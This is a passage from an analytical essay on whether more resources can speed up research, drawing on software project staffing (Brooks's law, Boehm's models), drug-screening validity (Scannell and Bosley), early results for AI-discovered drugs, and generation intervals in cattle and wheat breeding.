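In Mansfield's data, firms often started one stage of a project before finishing the previous one, and the lengths of the stages added up to about 140% of the total duration. If each stage had taken just as long but none had overlapped, the average project would have taken about 40% longer, or about 60% longer in chemicals. Building and testing a prototype or pilot plant took half of the total time but accounted for only 29% of the cost, so a tool that speeds up this stage may save more time than the stage's share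 of the budget suggests.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) found support for this view in 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. They estimate that only 12% would have cost more if firms had speeded them up, and that finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average.

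These results are compatible with projects having a minimum duration. Offices, managers and rented equipment cost money every month, so moving faster saves money until the cost of hurrying exceeds the savings. Most of the oil and gas projects were apparently slow enough that speeding up would still have saved money. They were investments in new facilities, which probably involve less trial and error than research, but they suggest that a project can take a long time even when it is far from its maximum speed.

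### OS/360 and Brooks's law

People have argued about extra staff most in software. In the mid-1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak. According to Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the system was late, cost several times its estimate, and needed more memory than planned.

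One decision came close to testing whether extra staff would save time. A manager with 10 people wanted ten months to write the system's specifications, three months more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise be idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, so having 15 times as many people didn't save the three months their manager had promised. Brooks also estimated that inconsistencies in their design added a year to debugging. Nobody can be sure that the smaller team would have done better, since it never did the job.

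Brooks summed up the experience in what programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." People who already know the system have to train the new ones, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 1,225 for 50.

Suppose each pair has to spend 1% of both people's time communicating. A team of 10 then does the work of 9.1 people who don't need to communicate, and a team of 50 does the work of 25.5. A team of 100 does the work of only one, because each member spends 99% of their time communicating. Beyond about 50 people, every addition slows the project down. The formula for E doesn't allow for this, because extra inputs in it can become useless but never harmful.

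Large projects avoid this outcome by limiting who talks to whom. If the 50 people form five teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 1,225 to 235. At the same 1% per pair, the 50 people now do the work of about 45. This only works if the program divides into five parts that the teams can write fairly independently.

Brooks admitted that his law was a gross oversimplification, and later work supports a weaker version. In 1989 Tarek Abdel-Hamid tested the law with a computer simulation of a software project, in which adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. New programmers who arrive early enough can make up for the time spent training them. The exact results depend on the simulation's assumptions about training and communication, so they are better evidence that the law has exceptions than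 that any particular staffing rule is right.

### How far a software schedule can shrink

Barry Boehm, then at the aerospace company TRW, studied 63 completed software projects for *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He calculated a normal duration for each project from the amount of work it involved, and found that almost none had finished in less than 75% of that time. In his cost model, finishing in 75% of the normal time takes 23% more total effort, so the team must be 64% larger on average (1.23 / 0.75 = 1.64). In a revised model published in 2000, Boehm and colleagues raised the extra effort to 43%, which nearly doubles the average team size.

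If a normal software project needs at least 75% of its usual time, it can go at most a third faster than usual. Managers who already staff their projects sensibly would then gain little from extra hiring, however many people they hired.

But the data may lack faster projects for other reasons. Few managers may have had the money or enough experienced programmers to try. Boehm's sample also included only finished projects, so it would miss any that attempted an extreme schedule and were never finished.

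Estimates of the extra effort needed to shorten a project also differ widely. Lawrence Putnam's 1978 model makes effort inversely proportional to the fourth power of the duration, so cutting the schedule to 75% takes 3.2 times the effort, compared with 1.23 times in Boehm's first model. Putnam's equation has no minimum duration, although users of the model add one. It is equivalent to Jones's equation with λ = 0.2, so a project can always go twice as fast, but only with 32 times the staff. This is effectively a limit on speed for most managers, but not for a forecaster considering millions of extra workers.

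### Better tools for programmers

All these figures describe human programmers working with the tools of their time, long before AI agents wrote software. Several later tools plausibly lowered the minimum duration. Modular design raises P by dividing a program into parts with agreed connections, so that people can change one part without understanding the rest. Version control also raises P, by merging the changes that programmers make separately.

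The Linux operating system shows how far these methods can go. Around 2,000 programmers contribute to each new version of its core, which appears every nine or ten weeks. If every programmer had to communicate with every other, as Brooks feared, about two million pairs of people would have to stay in touch. But most of the changes are independent of each other, so Linux is much better evidence that many people can work at once than that a difficult change now takes less time.

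Automated testing can shorten the wait between one change and the next. If a programmer writes a change in one day and colleagues take five days to test it by hand, a chain of ten dependent changes takes 60 working days. If a computer runs the same tests in an hour, the chain takes about 11 days. Hiring more testers might also have saved some of that time.

There is little direct evidence on how far these tools reduced the minimum. Mansfield's chapter in Kelly and colleagues cites Frank Lynn's finding that new technology got from proof of feasibility to the market much faster than it had before the Second World War. Better tools could explain this, but so could larger research budgets or a shift towards easier products. A convincing study would have teams of different sizes build the same program with old and new tools. Such experiments are expensive and seem to be very rare.

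### From one project to a whole field

A minimum duration for each project doesn't limit how many projects a field can run at once, as with the thousand independent improvements to the robot factory.

*Productivity of Defense RDT&E* (Trozzo, 1971) is one of the few studies from the period to look at a whole programme. Earlier work on weapons had concentrated on individual systems that succeeded, so it left out the money spent on failures. Trozzo compared all US military spending on aircraft development with the number of new aircraft that entered service. The estimates imply that by 1970 about $1,500 million a year would produce one new aircraft a year, and about $1,800 million would produce two.

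On these figures, a fifth more money doubled the output, whereas near a ceiling one would expect extra money to add little. Trozzo called the study exploratory, and it counts every new aircraft equally, however great or modest the advance. Still, it suggests that a programme can have a lot of room to grow even if none of its projects could go much faster.

The minimum would still matter if engineers couldn't design the next fighter until they had flown the current one. Extra firms would then produce more kinds of fighter, but no more generations per decade.

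Separate teams may also repeat each other's work, which can't show up in data on single projects. Scherer simulated this by throwing darts at random at a board with 100 squares, each representing a possible product with its own payoff. A hundred throws produced about 36 duplicate hits on average, so they found only about 64 of the products. By the same arithmetic, another hundred throws would find about 23 more. Throwing all the darts at once takes no longer than throwing one, but each added dart is less likely to hit a new square.

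## Drug screening: testing more compounds or using a better test

In Scherer's dart game, the players could see at once what each square was worth. But a drug company may have a million compounds to choose from, and it learns for certain which ones help patients only by giving them to patients, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. So it first screens the compounds with cheaper tests on proteins, cells and animals, and sends only a few into human trials. To improve the search, it can screen more compounds or use tests that better predict what will happen in people.

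### Faster screening, fewer drugs per dollar

Towards the end of the twentieth century, drug companies made and tested far more compounds. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes many compounds by joining the same building blocks in different combinations, let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. From the mid-1990s, high-throughput screening, in which robots test compounds in trays of tiny wells, cut the cost of testing a collection against a protein about tenfold. Scannell and Bosley (2016) cite these figures in *When Quality Beats Quantity* and add that DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

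Meanwhile, new drugs kept getting more expensive to develop. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a hundredfold fall. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" backwards. Approvals held fairly steady at 20 to 30 a year, but spending rose enormously.

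The fall has since stopped. Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, describes a modest improvement after 2010, as approvals roughly doubled. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. In a later interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell calls the trend since 2010 flat. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed the 200 largest firms and more than 80,000 clinical trials, also found that the decline had stabilised, but put the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion.

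The decline began about four decades before high-throughput screening, so faster screening can't have started it. The puzzle is why testing so many more compounds did so little to reverse it.

### Scannell and Bosley's decision model

Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a series of decisions about which compounds to keep. Suppose that A of the starting compounds would eventually win approval and U would not. A test's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good compounds it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones it passes. After three tests, the ratio of good to bad compounds is:

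(A/U) × (TPR₁/FPR₁) × (TPR₂/FPR₂) × (TPR₃/FPR₃)

Suppose one compound in 1,000 would work, and a company screens compounds with three tests in a row. If each test passes 80% of the good compounds and 10% of the bad ones, it multiplies the ratio of good compounds to bad ones by eight, and the company ends up with about one good compound for every two bad ones. If each test passes 20% of the bad ones instead, the company ends up with about one good compound for every 16 bad ones.

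How well a test separates good compounds from bad ones depends on its predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking of compounds matches their ranking on a later, more definitive measure, ideally how well they work in patients. Scannell and Bosley express predictive validity as a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 1 the test ranks compounds perfectly, and at ρ = 0 its ranking is no better than chance. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. A mouse test could be perfectly repeatable and still be useless for predicting what happens in people.

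In the model, test scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The company keeps every compound that scores above some threshold. If it keeps only the top thousandth, it has to screen about 1,000 compounds for each one it keeps, so a stricter threshold requires more screening.

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising ρ by 0.1 did more to increase the share of good compounds among those kept than screening ten times as many. The model gives these shares when one compound in 100 is good:

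| Correlation of the test with the outcome | Screening 1,000 for each one kept | Screening 10,000 for each one kept | Screening 1,000, with the correlation 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 23.1% | 34.5% | 35.3% |

With the poor test, a hundredfold increase in volume raises the share only to 3.0%. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise companies to find a good test first, then speed it up.

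Screening more compounds sometimes helps more than using a better test. If only one compound in 100,000 is good, ρ is 0.5, and 1,000 compounds are screened for each one kept, about one in 600 of the kept compounds is good. Screening ten times as many for each one kept improves this to one in 220, while raising ρ to 0.6 improves it only to one in 320.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In another of their examples, each test passes the top tenth of compounds. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. Adding a test can even lower the share of good compounds, if its results agree closely with those of the first test but poorly with what happens in patients.

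### Why volume adds so little

A simpler calculation helps to explain the result. Suppose a company tests N compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If we measure both scores and true quality in standard deviations from the average, then:

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × luck

Luck here means everything about the compound that the test misses. It averages zero and is unrelated to the score, so choosing a high score doesn't improve it. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ times its expected score, which is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution.

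| Compounds tested | Expected top score | Expected quality, ρ = 0.5 | Expected quality, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 2.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

If a company tests 1,000 compounds at ρ = 0.5, testing ten times as many raises quality from 1.62 to 1.93, while raising ρ to 0.6 raises it to 1.94. Quality is directly proportional to ρ, but the top score grows slowly with the number of compounds N, roughly like √(2 ln N) for large N, because very high scores are rare on a bell curve. At ρ = 0.5, the company would need to test about 12 billion compounds to do as well as it would with a perfect test on 1,000.

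But the top score never stops rising as labs test more compounds, so this formula has no ceiling. Drug screening is therefore good evidence for the practical advice to improve the tool once labs are testing many compounds, but weaker evidence for the mathematical claim that a ceiling exists.

If the company uses its extra equipment to repeat tests rather than to try new compounds, it can improve the test's accuracy only up to a limit. Repeating a test averages out random error, but it can't correct a mismatch between mice and people. Suppose half the variation in a single run is random error, and the test would have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome without that error. One run then has a correlation of about 0.35 and the average of four runs has about 0.45, but the correlation can't exceed 0.5 however many runs are averaged.

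Screening more compounds can also lead to a worse pick. Suppose one compound in 10,000 glows under the scanner and gets the top reading whatever its effect on the disease. The top-scoring compound is one of these false positives about 10% of the time with 1,000 compounds, 63% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. If ρ is 0.5 for all the other compounds, the expected quality of the top scorer falls from 1.47 to 0.71 and then to almost zero. Chemists can catch these false positives with a second test that works differently, which makes large screens useful again.

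### Explanations for the decline

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests tend to fall out of use because they succeed. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies found effective drugs with them. Once the patents expired, those drugs became cheap generics, and companies could earn little by finding more. They moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the available tests are poor. The average predictive validity of the tests in use could therefore fall even if no individual test got worse.

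Some older methods also produced more information per compound. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell describes how chemists developing drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s did some of the work in live animals. They could measure acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug at the same time. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it could reveal problems that a test on an isolated protein would miss.

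The recent rise in approvals also fits this explanation. Genetic methods have helped researchers build better tests for rare diseases with simple genetic causes, and many of the new drugs treat these diseases.

But nobody has measured how the average validity of tests has changed. To do so, researchers would have to give large numbers of compounds to people, including many that had failed the earlier tests. The model shows that a small fall in validity could have cancelled huge gains in volume, which is different from showing that it did. Scannell and Bosley criticise the popular idea that the easy discoveries have run out, partly because its supporters often infer the difficulty from the same falling productivity they want to explain. Their own explanation has a similar weakness until someone measures validity separately. (Scannell also used to run a consultancy on the validity of such tests,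 and so had a professional interest in the subject.)

There are several other plausible causes:

- **A higher bar.** A new drug has to compete with every good old one. Generics usually cost about a tenth as much as the branded versions they replace. They made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today.
- **Regulation.** The United States tightened its rules in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, and later scandals added requirements that regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell now thinks that this caution mostly reflects what society expects.
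- **Spending habits.** While profits were high, companies tended to respond to problems by adding money and people, which raised the cost of each drug.
- **Fewer easy targets.** Companies may have found most of the drugs that act on well-understood parts of the body. Scannell doubts that targets in general are scarce, since many remain unexploited.

These causes overlap, since cheap generics are one reason companies moved to diseases with poor tests. Scannell complains that the literature lists many causes without ranking them well. So we can't tell from the decline in drugs per dollar how much poor tests hurt the industry. The selection calculation doesn't depend on the answer, because companies would still pick better compounds with a better test even if regulation had caused most of the decline.

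### Why companies don't buy better tests

Companies have less reason to pay for better tests, even valuable ones, because they often can't keep the benefits. Suppose a company develops a better cancer test, uses it to find a promising protein to target, and publishes its first results in patients. Its competitors can now make drugs against the same protein without paying for the test. Patents protect new compounds much better than they protect knowledge of which protein to target.

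Standard ways of valuing drugs give each trial stage a fixed chance of success and treat the stages as independent. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), by Scannell and John Mellnik, criticises them for ignoring the quality of decisions. Scannell and Mellnik instead calculate the pass rate from the share of drugs that are good and the trial's true and false positive rates.

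Suppose 20% of the drugs entering a trial are good. If the trial passes 80% of the good drugs and 40% of the bad ones, 48% of all drugs pass, and a third of those are good. A better trial that still passes 80% of the good drugs but only 20% of the bad ones passes 32% of all drugs, and half of those are good. The standard method would include the lower pass rate but not the better odds at the next stage, so it would count the improvement as a loss.

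### Whether AI improves the test

AI could help companies test more compounds or use better tests. A program that predicts how strongly molecules bind to a protein lets a company consider many more molecules, but most of that effort is wasted if the protein has little to do with the disease. Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor biological models just "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He was more enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology, such as data from human patients, and use AI to get more out of it.

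Clinical trials offer some evidence. Phase 1 trials mainly check a drug's safety and dose in a small group, and phase 2 trials are the first real check of whether it works in patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 but only about 40% in phase 2. According to ProMarket, the analysis covered about two dozen molecules, and historical success rates are about 50% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2.

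AI seems to have become good at predicting whether a molecule will behave well in the body, but not yet much better at predicting whether it will treat the disease. The first ability still improves predictive validity, since fewer drugs fail for reasons of chemistry or safety, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of picking the wrong biological target.

The 40% figure for phase 2 is very uncertain, though. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a comparison by the data company PitchBook, which used a current industry average of 29% for phase 2 but counted only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. Four successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, so the data can't yet distinguish a large improvement from none.

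More recent results are mixed. Bilodeau reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (July 2026) that few AI drugs had reached trials and that their early advantage might not last. Verge Genomics, for example, used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got beyond an early trial.

China has approved a Covid drug developed with AI and DNA-encoded libraries, which let chemists test huge numbers of compounds together by attaching a DNA label to each. The Russian state outlet RT, in *China da luz verde a su primer medicamento creado con apoyo de IA* (2026), reported that development took three and a half years. Scannell thinks focusing on a single molecular target may well be right in some areas, including viral infections. If so, testing many more compounds would be most useful there, as the model predicts for tests with high validity.

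The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by Takeda. In two large trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. It also beat an approved competitor in a direct comparison, as Gardner reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

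Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess just over 13,000 compounds. That is a small number by the standards of high-throughput screening, so better predictions probably mattered more than volume. But biologists already knew the target, and Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The success therefore supports using computers to design better molecules, but has little bearing on whether AI can find better targets.

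Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a more direct test of that. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on a placebo. A trial this small could easily overstate the benefit. A larger trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029.

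## Cattle and wheat breeding: shortening the wait between generations

Breeders, like drug companies, look for the best of many candidates, but they then breed from the animals or plants they choose and search again among the offspring. The next round can't begin until the offspring are old enough to reproduce, so having more animals or plants doesn't shorten the wait.

Breeders care about progress per year rather than per generation. *Generation intervals in the age of genomics*, in Hoard's Dairyman, compares a breeder who adds 1,000 pounds to milk yield every ten years, or 100 pounds a year, with one who adds only 400 pounds every two years, or 200 pounds a year.

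### The breeder's equation

The standard formula for this is the breeder's equation:

yearly gain = (i × r × σ) / L

- i is selection intensity, which is how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate in the breeder's ranking, measured in standard deviations. More candidates raise it, but slowly, for the same reason that screening more compounds adds little.
- r is accuracy, the correlation between an animal's estimated genetic merit and its true merit. Money can raise it by paying for more measurements, but it can't exceed one.
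- σ is genetic variation, the standard deviation of true merit among the candidates. Breeders can widen it by bringing in animals from other populations, though these may be worse on average. Breeding from a few families narrows it.
- L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. It is a form of generation time, the time one full round of improvement takes (which also matters for AI systems that help to build their successors). Extra animals and staff don't make a calf grow up sooner.

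Extra measurement soon adds little to accuracy. Bulls give no milk, so breeders traditionally judged a bull by its daughters. With n daughters, the accuracy is about √(n/(n + k)), where k is about 12 for a trait with a heritability of 0.3, meaning that genes account for 30% of the variation between cows. Ten daughters give an accuracy of 0.67, 50 give 0.90 and 500 give 0.99. Going from 50 daughters per bull to 500 therefore raises accuracy by only 10%.

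The example below compares adding more candidate bulls with using a faster test. It assumes that breeders initially wait for milk records from a bull's daughters before judging him, and that a DNA test would let them use bulls much younger but judge them less accurately.

| | Intensity | Accuracy | Interval | Yearly gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 100, judged by daughters | 2.67 | 0.9 | 7 years | 0.34 |
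| Best 1 in 1,000, judged by daughters | 3.37 | 0.9 | 7 years | 0.43 |
| Best 1 in 100, judged by DNA | 2.67 | 0.7 | 2.5 years | 0.75 |

Choosing from ten times as many candidates raises the yearly gain by 26%. The DNA test multiplies it by about 2.2, even though each choice is less accurate. To match the DNA test while still waiting seven years, breeders would have to pick the best bull out of more than 100 million, and the United States has only about nine million dairy cows.

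Extra candidates add more after the generation interval falls. Having ten times as many still raises the annual gain by 26%, but the gain is now larger, so the increase is 0.20 standard deviations a year instead of 0.09.

### Judging a bull without its daughters

When breeders judged a bull by its daughters, each generation took more than five years, even with no delays. The bull had to reach about one year old before it could provide semen. Its daughters were born nine months later, had their own first calves at about two, and then gave milk for most of a year before breeders had a full record. If the bull turned out well, its next sons were born nine months after that. A company could test a thousand bulls at once instead of a hundred, but the results would take just as long.

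In practice the wait was longer. In 1991 Van Tassell and Van Vleck estimated that 11 years separated bulls from their sons in their most recent US Holstein data. By the early 1990s the gap had fallen to between seven and eight years, long before DNA tests, so some of the delay must have come from how breeders ran their programmes.

Genomic selection removed most of the remaining wait. Geneticists take a large set of animals with known records, read their DNA at tens of thousands of marker positions, and estimate how much each marker variant affects a trait. They can then add up the effects for a newborn calf to predict its merit before it has any offspring. Researchers proposed this in 1997 and 2001, but an affordable chip for reading cattle DNA reached the market only in 2008, according to *Agricultural Genomics*. The first official US evaluations followed in January 2009. *Genomic selection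 in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most matings used bulls with only a genomic evaluation.

*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) measured the results of genomic selection using records of more than 36 million Holstein cows and heifers. Net Merit is an index of expected lifetime profit that combines milk, health, fertility and other traits. The analysis separates fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows, because breeders select some groups much more carefully than others. Yearly gain is the sum of the four groups' advantages divided by the sum of their generation intervals.

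| US Holsteins, by offspring's year of birth | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of bulls' fathers | 6.8 years | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Age of cows' fathers | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Age of bulls' mothers | 4.2 years | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Age of cows' mothers | 3.9 years | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Total advantage of selected parents | $576 | $845 | $1,290 |
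| Yearly gain | $27 | $40 | $87 |

Yearly gain slightly more than doubled between the last two periods. By the table's figures, the shorter interval accounts for slightly less than half of this increase, though people often credit it with most. The shorter intervals alone would have raised yearly gain by 41%, and the greater advantage of the selected parents alone would have raised it by 53%. The DNA test seems to have contributed to both, since it let breeders use bulls sooner and compare many more calves cheaply. By 2025 the US database held more than 10 million genotypes, over nine million of them from females, according to Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*.

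The table also shows that the old yearly gain was not a fixed limit. It rose by half between the first two periods, mostly before genomic selection was in use, even though the intervals hardly changed. The number of generations per decade was limited, but breeders were still finding ways to get more gain from each generation.

The improvement varied a lot between traits. In the same team's 2016 analysis of separate traits, yearly gain rose by about 50–100% for milk, fat and protein, and three- to fourfold for fertility, length of productive life and resistance to udder infection. These last traits have low heritability, so tests on daughters were weak. At a heritability of 0.04, 50 daughters give an accuracy of only 0.58. But progress on these traits had been close to zero before, so a small absolute improvement was enough to multiply it by four.

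Later figures show an effect of similar overall size. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *The Effect of Genomics* reports that the yearly gain in Net Merit among Holstein bulls on the market rose from $40.33 in 2005–2010 to $79.20 in 2016–2020.

Other breeds benefited less from the same tool. In the Ruiz-López data, yearly gain rose by about 81% in Jerseys and 22% in Brown Swiss, which have a much smaller population and whose generation intervals fell by only a seventh. Predictions need records from many related animals, so breeders working with a small population can lack inputs even when they have the best technology.

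In France, yearly genetic gain rose by less than the shorter intervals between generations alone would have produced. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that the interval for Holstein bulls halved but yearly gain rose by only 33%, so gain per generation fell by about a third. In the Montbéliarde and Normande breeds, gain per generation fell by only about a tenth, and yearly gain rose by 50% and 71%, respectively.

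### Whether breeders had to wait

Breeders could have shortened the interval without a DNA test by choosing young bulls on their pedigree. *Improved precision of QTL mapping using a nonlinear Bayesian method* (2015) found an average accuracy of 0.52 for pedigree predictions of Holstein milk traits, and 0.61 for genomic predictions based on records from bulls. In the illustration above, an accuracy of 0.52 and an interval of 2.5 years would already make yearly gain 1.6 times what it was with daughters' records.

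That comparison makes the pedigree method look better than it is. Full brothers have the same pedigree, so the method can't show which brother inherited the better genes, and breeders who rely on it tend to pick whole families. The predictions also depend on ancestors whose daughters were tested. And a farmer buying semen from one bull may reasonably prefer a bull whose merit is reliably known to bulls that are better on average. Still, the seven-year wait was partly a choice breeders made for the sake of accuracy, and the DNA test let them wait less without giving up so much of it.

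Adding cows' records to the same genomic predictions raised their accuracy by about 5% in Holsteins, but did little or nothing for predictions of fertility. Extra data also helps genomic prediction, but far less than switching to it did.

### Inbreeding

Selecting animals from a few families raises inbreeding, which geneticists now measure as the share of an animal's DNA that is identical on both copies of its chromosomes because its parents shared an ancestor. Inbreeding exposes harmful recessive genes and lowers fertility. Shorter generations make it build up faster per year, even if each generation adds no more than before.

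*Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that average inbreeding among genotyped North American Holsteins rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016. With an average generation interval of 3.7 years, as in the Ruiz-López data, that is about two percentage points per generation. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* cites a recommended limit of 0.5–1% per generation on increases in inbreeding in small livestock populations. Although there are millions of Holsteins, a few popular bulls father so many of them that the breed genetically resembles a much smaller one.

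By another measure, genomic inbreeding in 2017 was 12.7% in Holstein bulls and 7.9% in cows, according to Milk SA's summary of *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle* (Guinan, Wiggans and colleagues, 2023). Doublet and colleagues found that French Holsteins lost diversity faster under genomic selection but the other two breeds did not, so the loss isn't inevitable.

If genetic variation were running out, σ would shrink and shorter intervals would achieve less and less. In *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle after several generations*, Cole and Null estimated how much further selection could go by constructing hypothetical cattle on a computer. One combined the breed's best version of each of the 29 non-sex chromosomes, and another had the best variant at every marker. For Holstein milk yield, the first scored 2.6 times as high as the best real animal and the second 9.4 times.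 Neither animal may be biologically possible, since a cow producing that much milk could have serious health problems, but the breed still seems to have plenty of useful variation.

### Wheat under lamps

After crossing two varieties, wheat breeders usually need four to six generations of inbreeding before the plants breed true and field trials can begin. In the field they get one or two generations a year. Money alone can shorten the wait somewhat, because breeders can send seed to a second site with a different growing season.

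Watson, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding*, grew up to six generations of spring wheat a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. They gave the plants 22 hours of light a day, which made them flower in 35–39 days, about half the usual time. In a similar set-up, they harvested the seed 14 days after flowering instead of letting it ripen. Drying takes about three days, and a four-day cold treatment helps the young seed germinate. The whole cycle takes about two months, so five generations take ten months instead of two and a half to five years in the field.

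Watson and colleagues doubt that the method would work directly on maize or rice, which flower in response to short days. Seed harvested early weighs less, and the plants that grow from it start about two days late and produce fewer seeds. Warmer rooms might speed growth further but could stress the plants. Growing plants under lamps may also reveal little about their yield or drought tolerance in a field.

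This last limit matters most for the length of a whole breeding programme. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes that a conventional programme takes eight years and that speed breeding compresses the first four into one. The programme then takes five years, so it is only 1.6 times as fast, even though the accelerated part is four times as fast. The later generations are the serial share in Amdahl's law, so the programme would still take four years even if the accelerated generations took no time at all.

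A breeding programme gains more when it spends fewer seasons in the field. *Acceleration of wheat breeding* (2023) describes a glasshouse system that produces four generations a year, even of winter wheat, which needs a long cold spell before it flowers. Even with one or two field tests included, the system cut breeding time by more than half.

In some crops, breeders can also skip the repeated inbreeding. Laboratories can grow a plant from a single pollen or egg cell and double its chromosomes, which produces a fully inbred line in one generation. Watson and colleagues note that this alternative can be more expensive. The five successive steps may therefore be necessary only for breeders who inbreed one generation at a time.

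### Breeding without calves

For US Holsteins the interval is now 2.2 years, according to Cole and Null. A bull that provides semen at about a year old and becomes a father nine months later would have an interval of 1.75 years, and Cole considers the intervals close to their biological minimum. Companies already collect semen from younger bulls and egg cells from heifer calves. Young bulls produce less semen, and of lower quality, so companies need more of them, and at this point extra animals do speed up breeding slightly.

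To shorten generations much further, breeders would have to avoid waiting for puberty and pregnancy. In a proposal called in vitro breeding, a laboratory would create embryos from the best parents, grow stem cells from them, read the cells' DNA and keep the best lines. It would then turn those cells into eggs and sperm to make the next embryos. Several generations could pass before a calf was born. The basic idea dates from the early 1990s, according to *25th ANNIVERSARY OF CLONING BY SOMATIC-CELL NUCLEAR TRANSFER*.

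*Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* (2018) proposed a generation time of two months, while *Livestock embryonic stem cells for reproductive biotechniques and genetic improvement* (2024) estimated three or four. Nobody had completed the cycle in cattle. According to *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* (2024), researchers had grown embryonic stem cells from cattle, but had turned such cells into eggs or sperm only in mice.

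According to the 2018 proposal, shortening generations from two and a half years to two months would make yearly gain 15 times as large if everything else stayed the same. But accuracy would probably fall, because the markers mostly lie near the genes that matter rather than in them, and each generation reshuffles the chromosomes and weakens the connection. Geneticists correct for this by measuring new cows, and Cole calls continued data collection essential.

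Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy falls by a fifth with every generation bred without new milk records. Turning an embryo into a cow with a full milk record takes about three and a half years. In that time a laboratory could complete 12 generations of three and a half months each, but with falling accuracy they would achieve only as much as 4.7 generations at full accuracy. Conventional breeders complete 1.6 generations in the same time, so the laboratory would make progress about three times as fast, instead of the seven and a half times that the shorter interval suggests. Even instant generations would add little, since the total can never exceed the equivalent of five generations at full accuracy. The wait for daughters to give milk, which the DNA test seemed to have removed, would again limit progress.

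### When a biological wait is a hard cap

In 1990, every part of the wait to judge a bull had a good biological reason. Calves have to grow up, pregnancies last nine months, and cows give milk only after calving. Genomic selection didn't speed up any of these processes, but it let breeders choose a bull without going through them a second time. The old minimum wait applied to one way of judging bulls, so it was a mistake to treat it as the minimum for breeding itself.

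Even when the biology behind a long wait is well understood, showing that the wait is a hard cap requires showing that every practical route to the goal includes it. The case for treating the two-year cattle generation as a hard cap is not very convincing, because the missing step already works in mice. Better tools can probably raise this limit, although success in mice doesn't guarantee success in cattle, and the idea is more than thirty years old.

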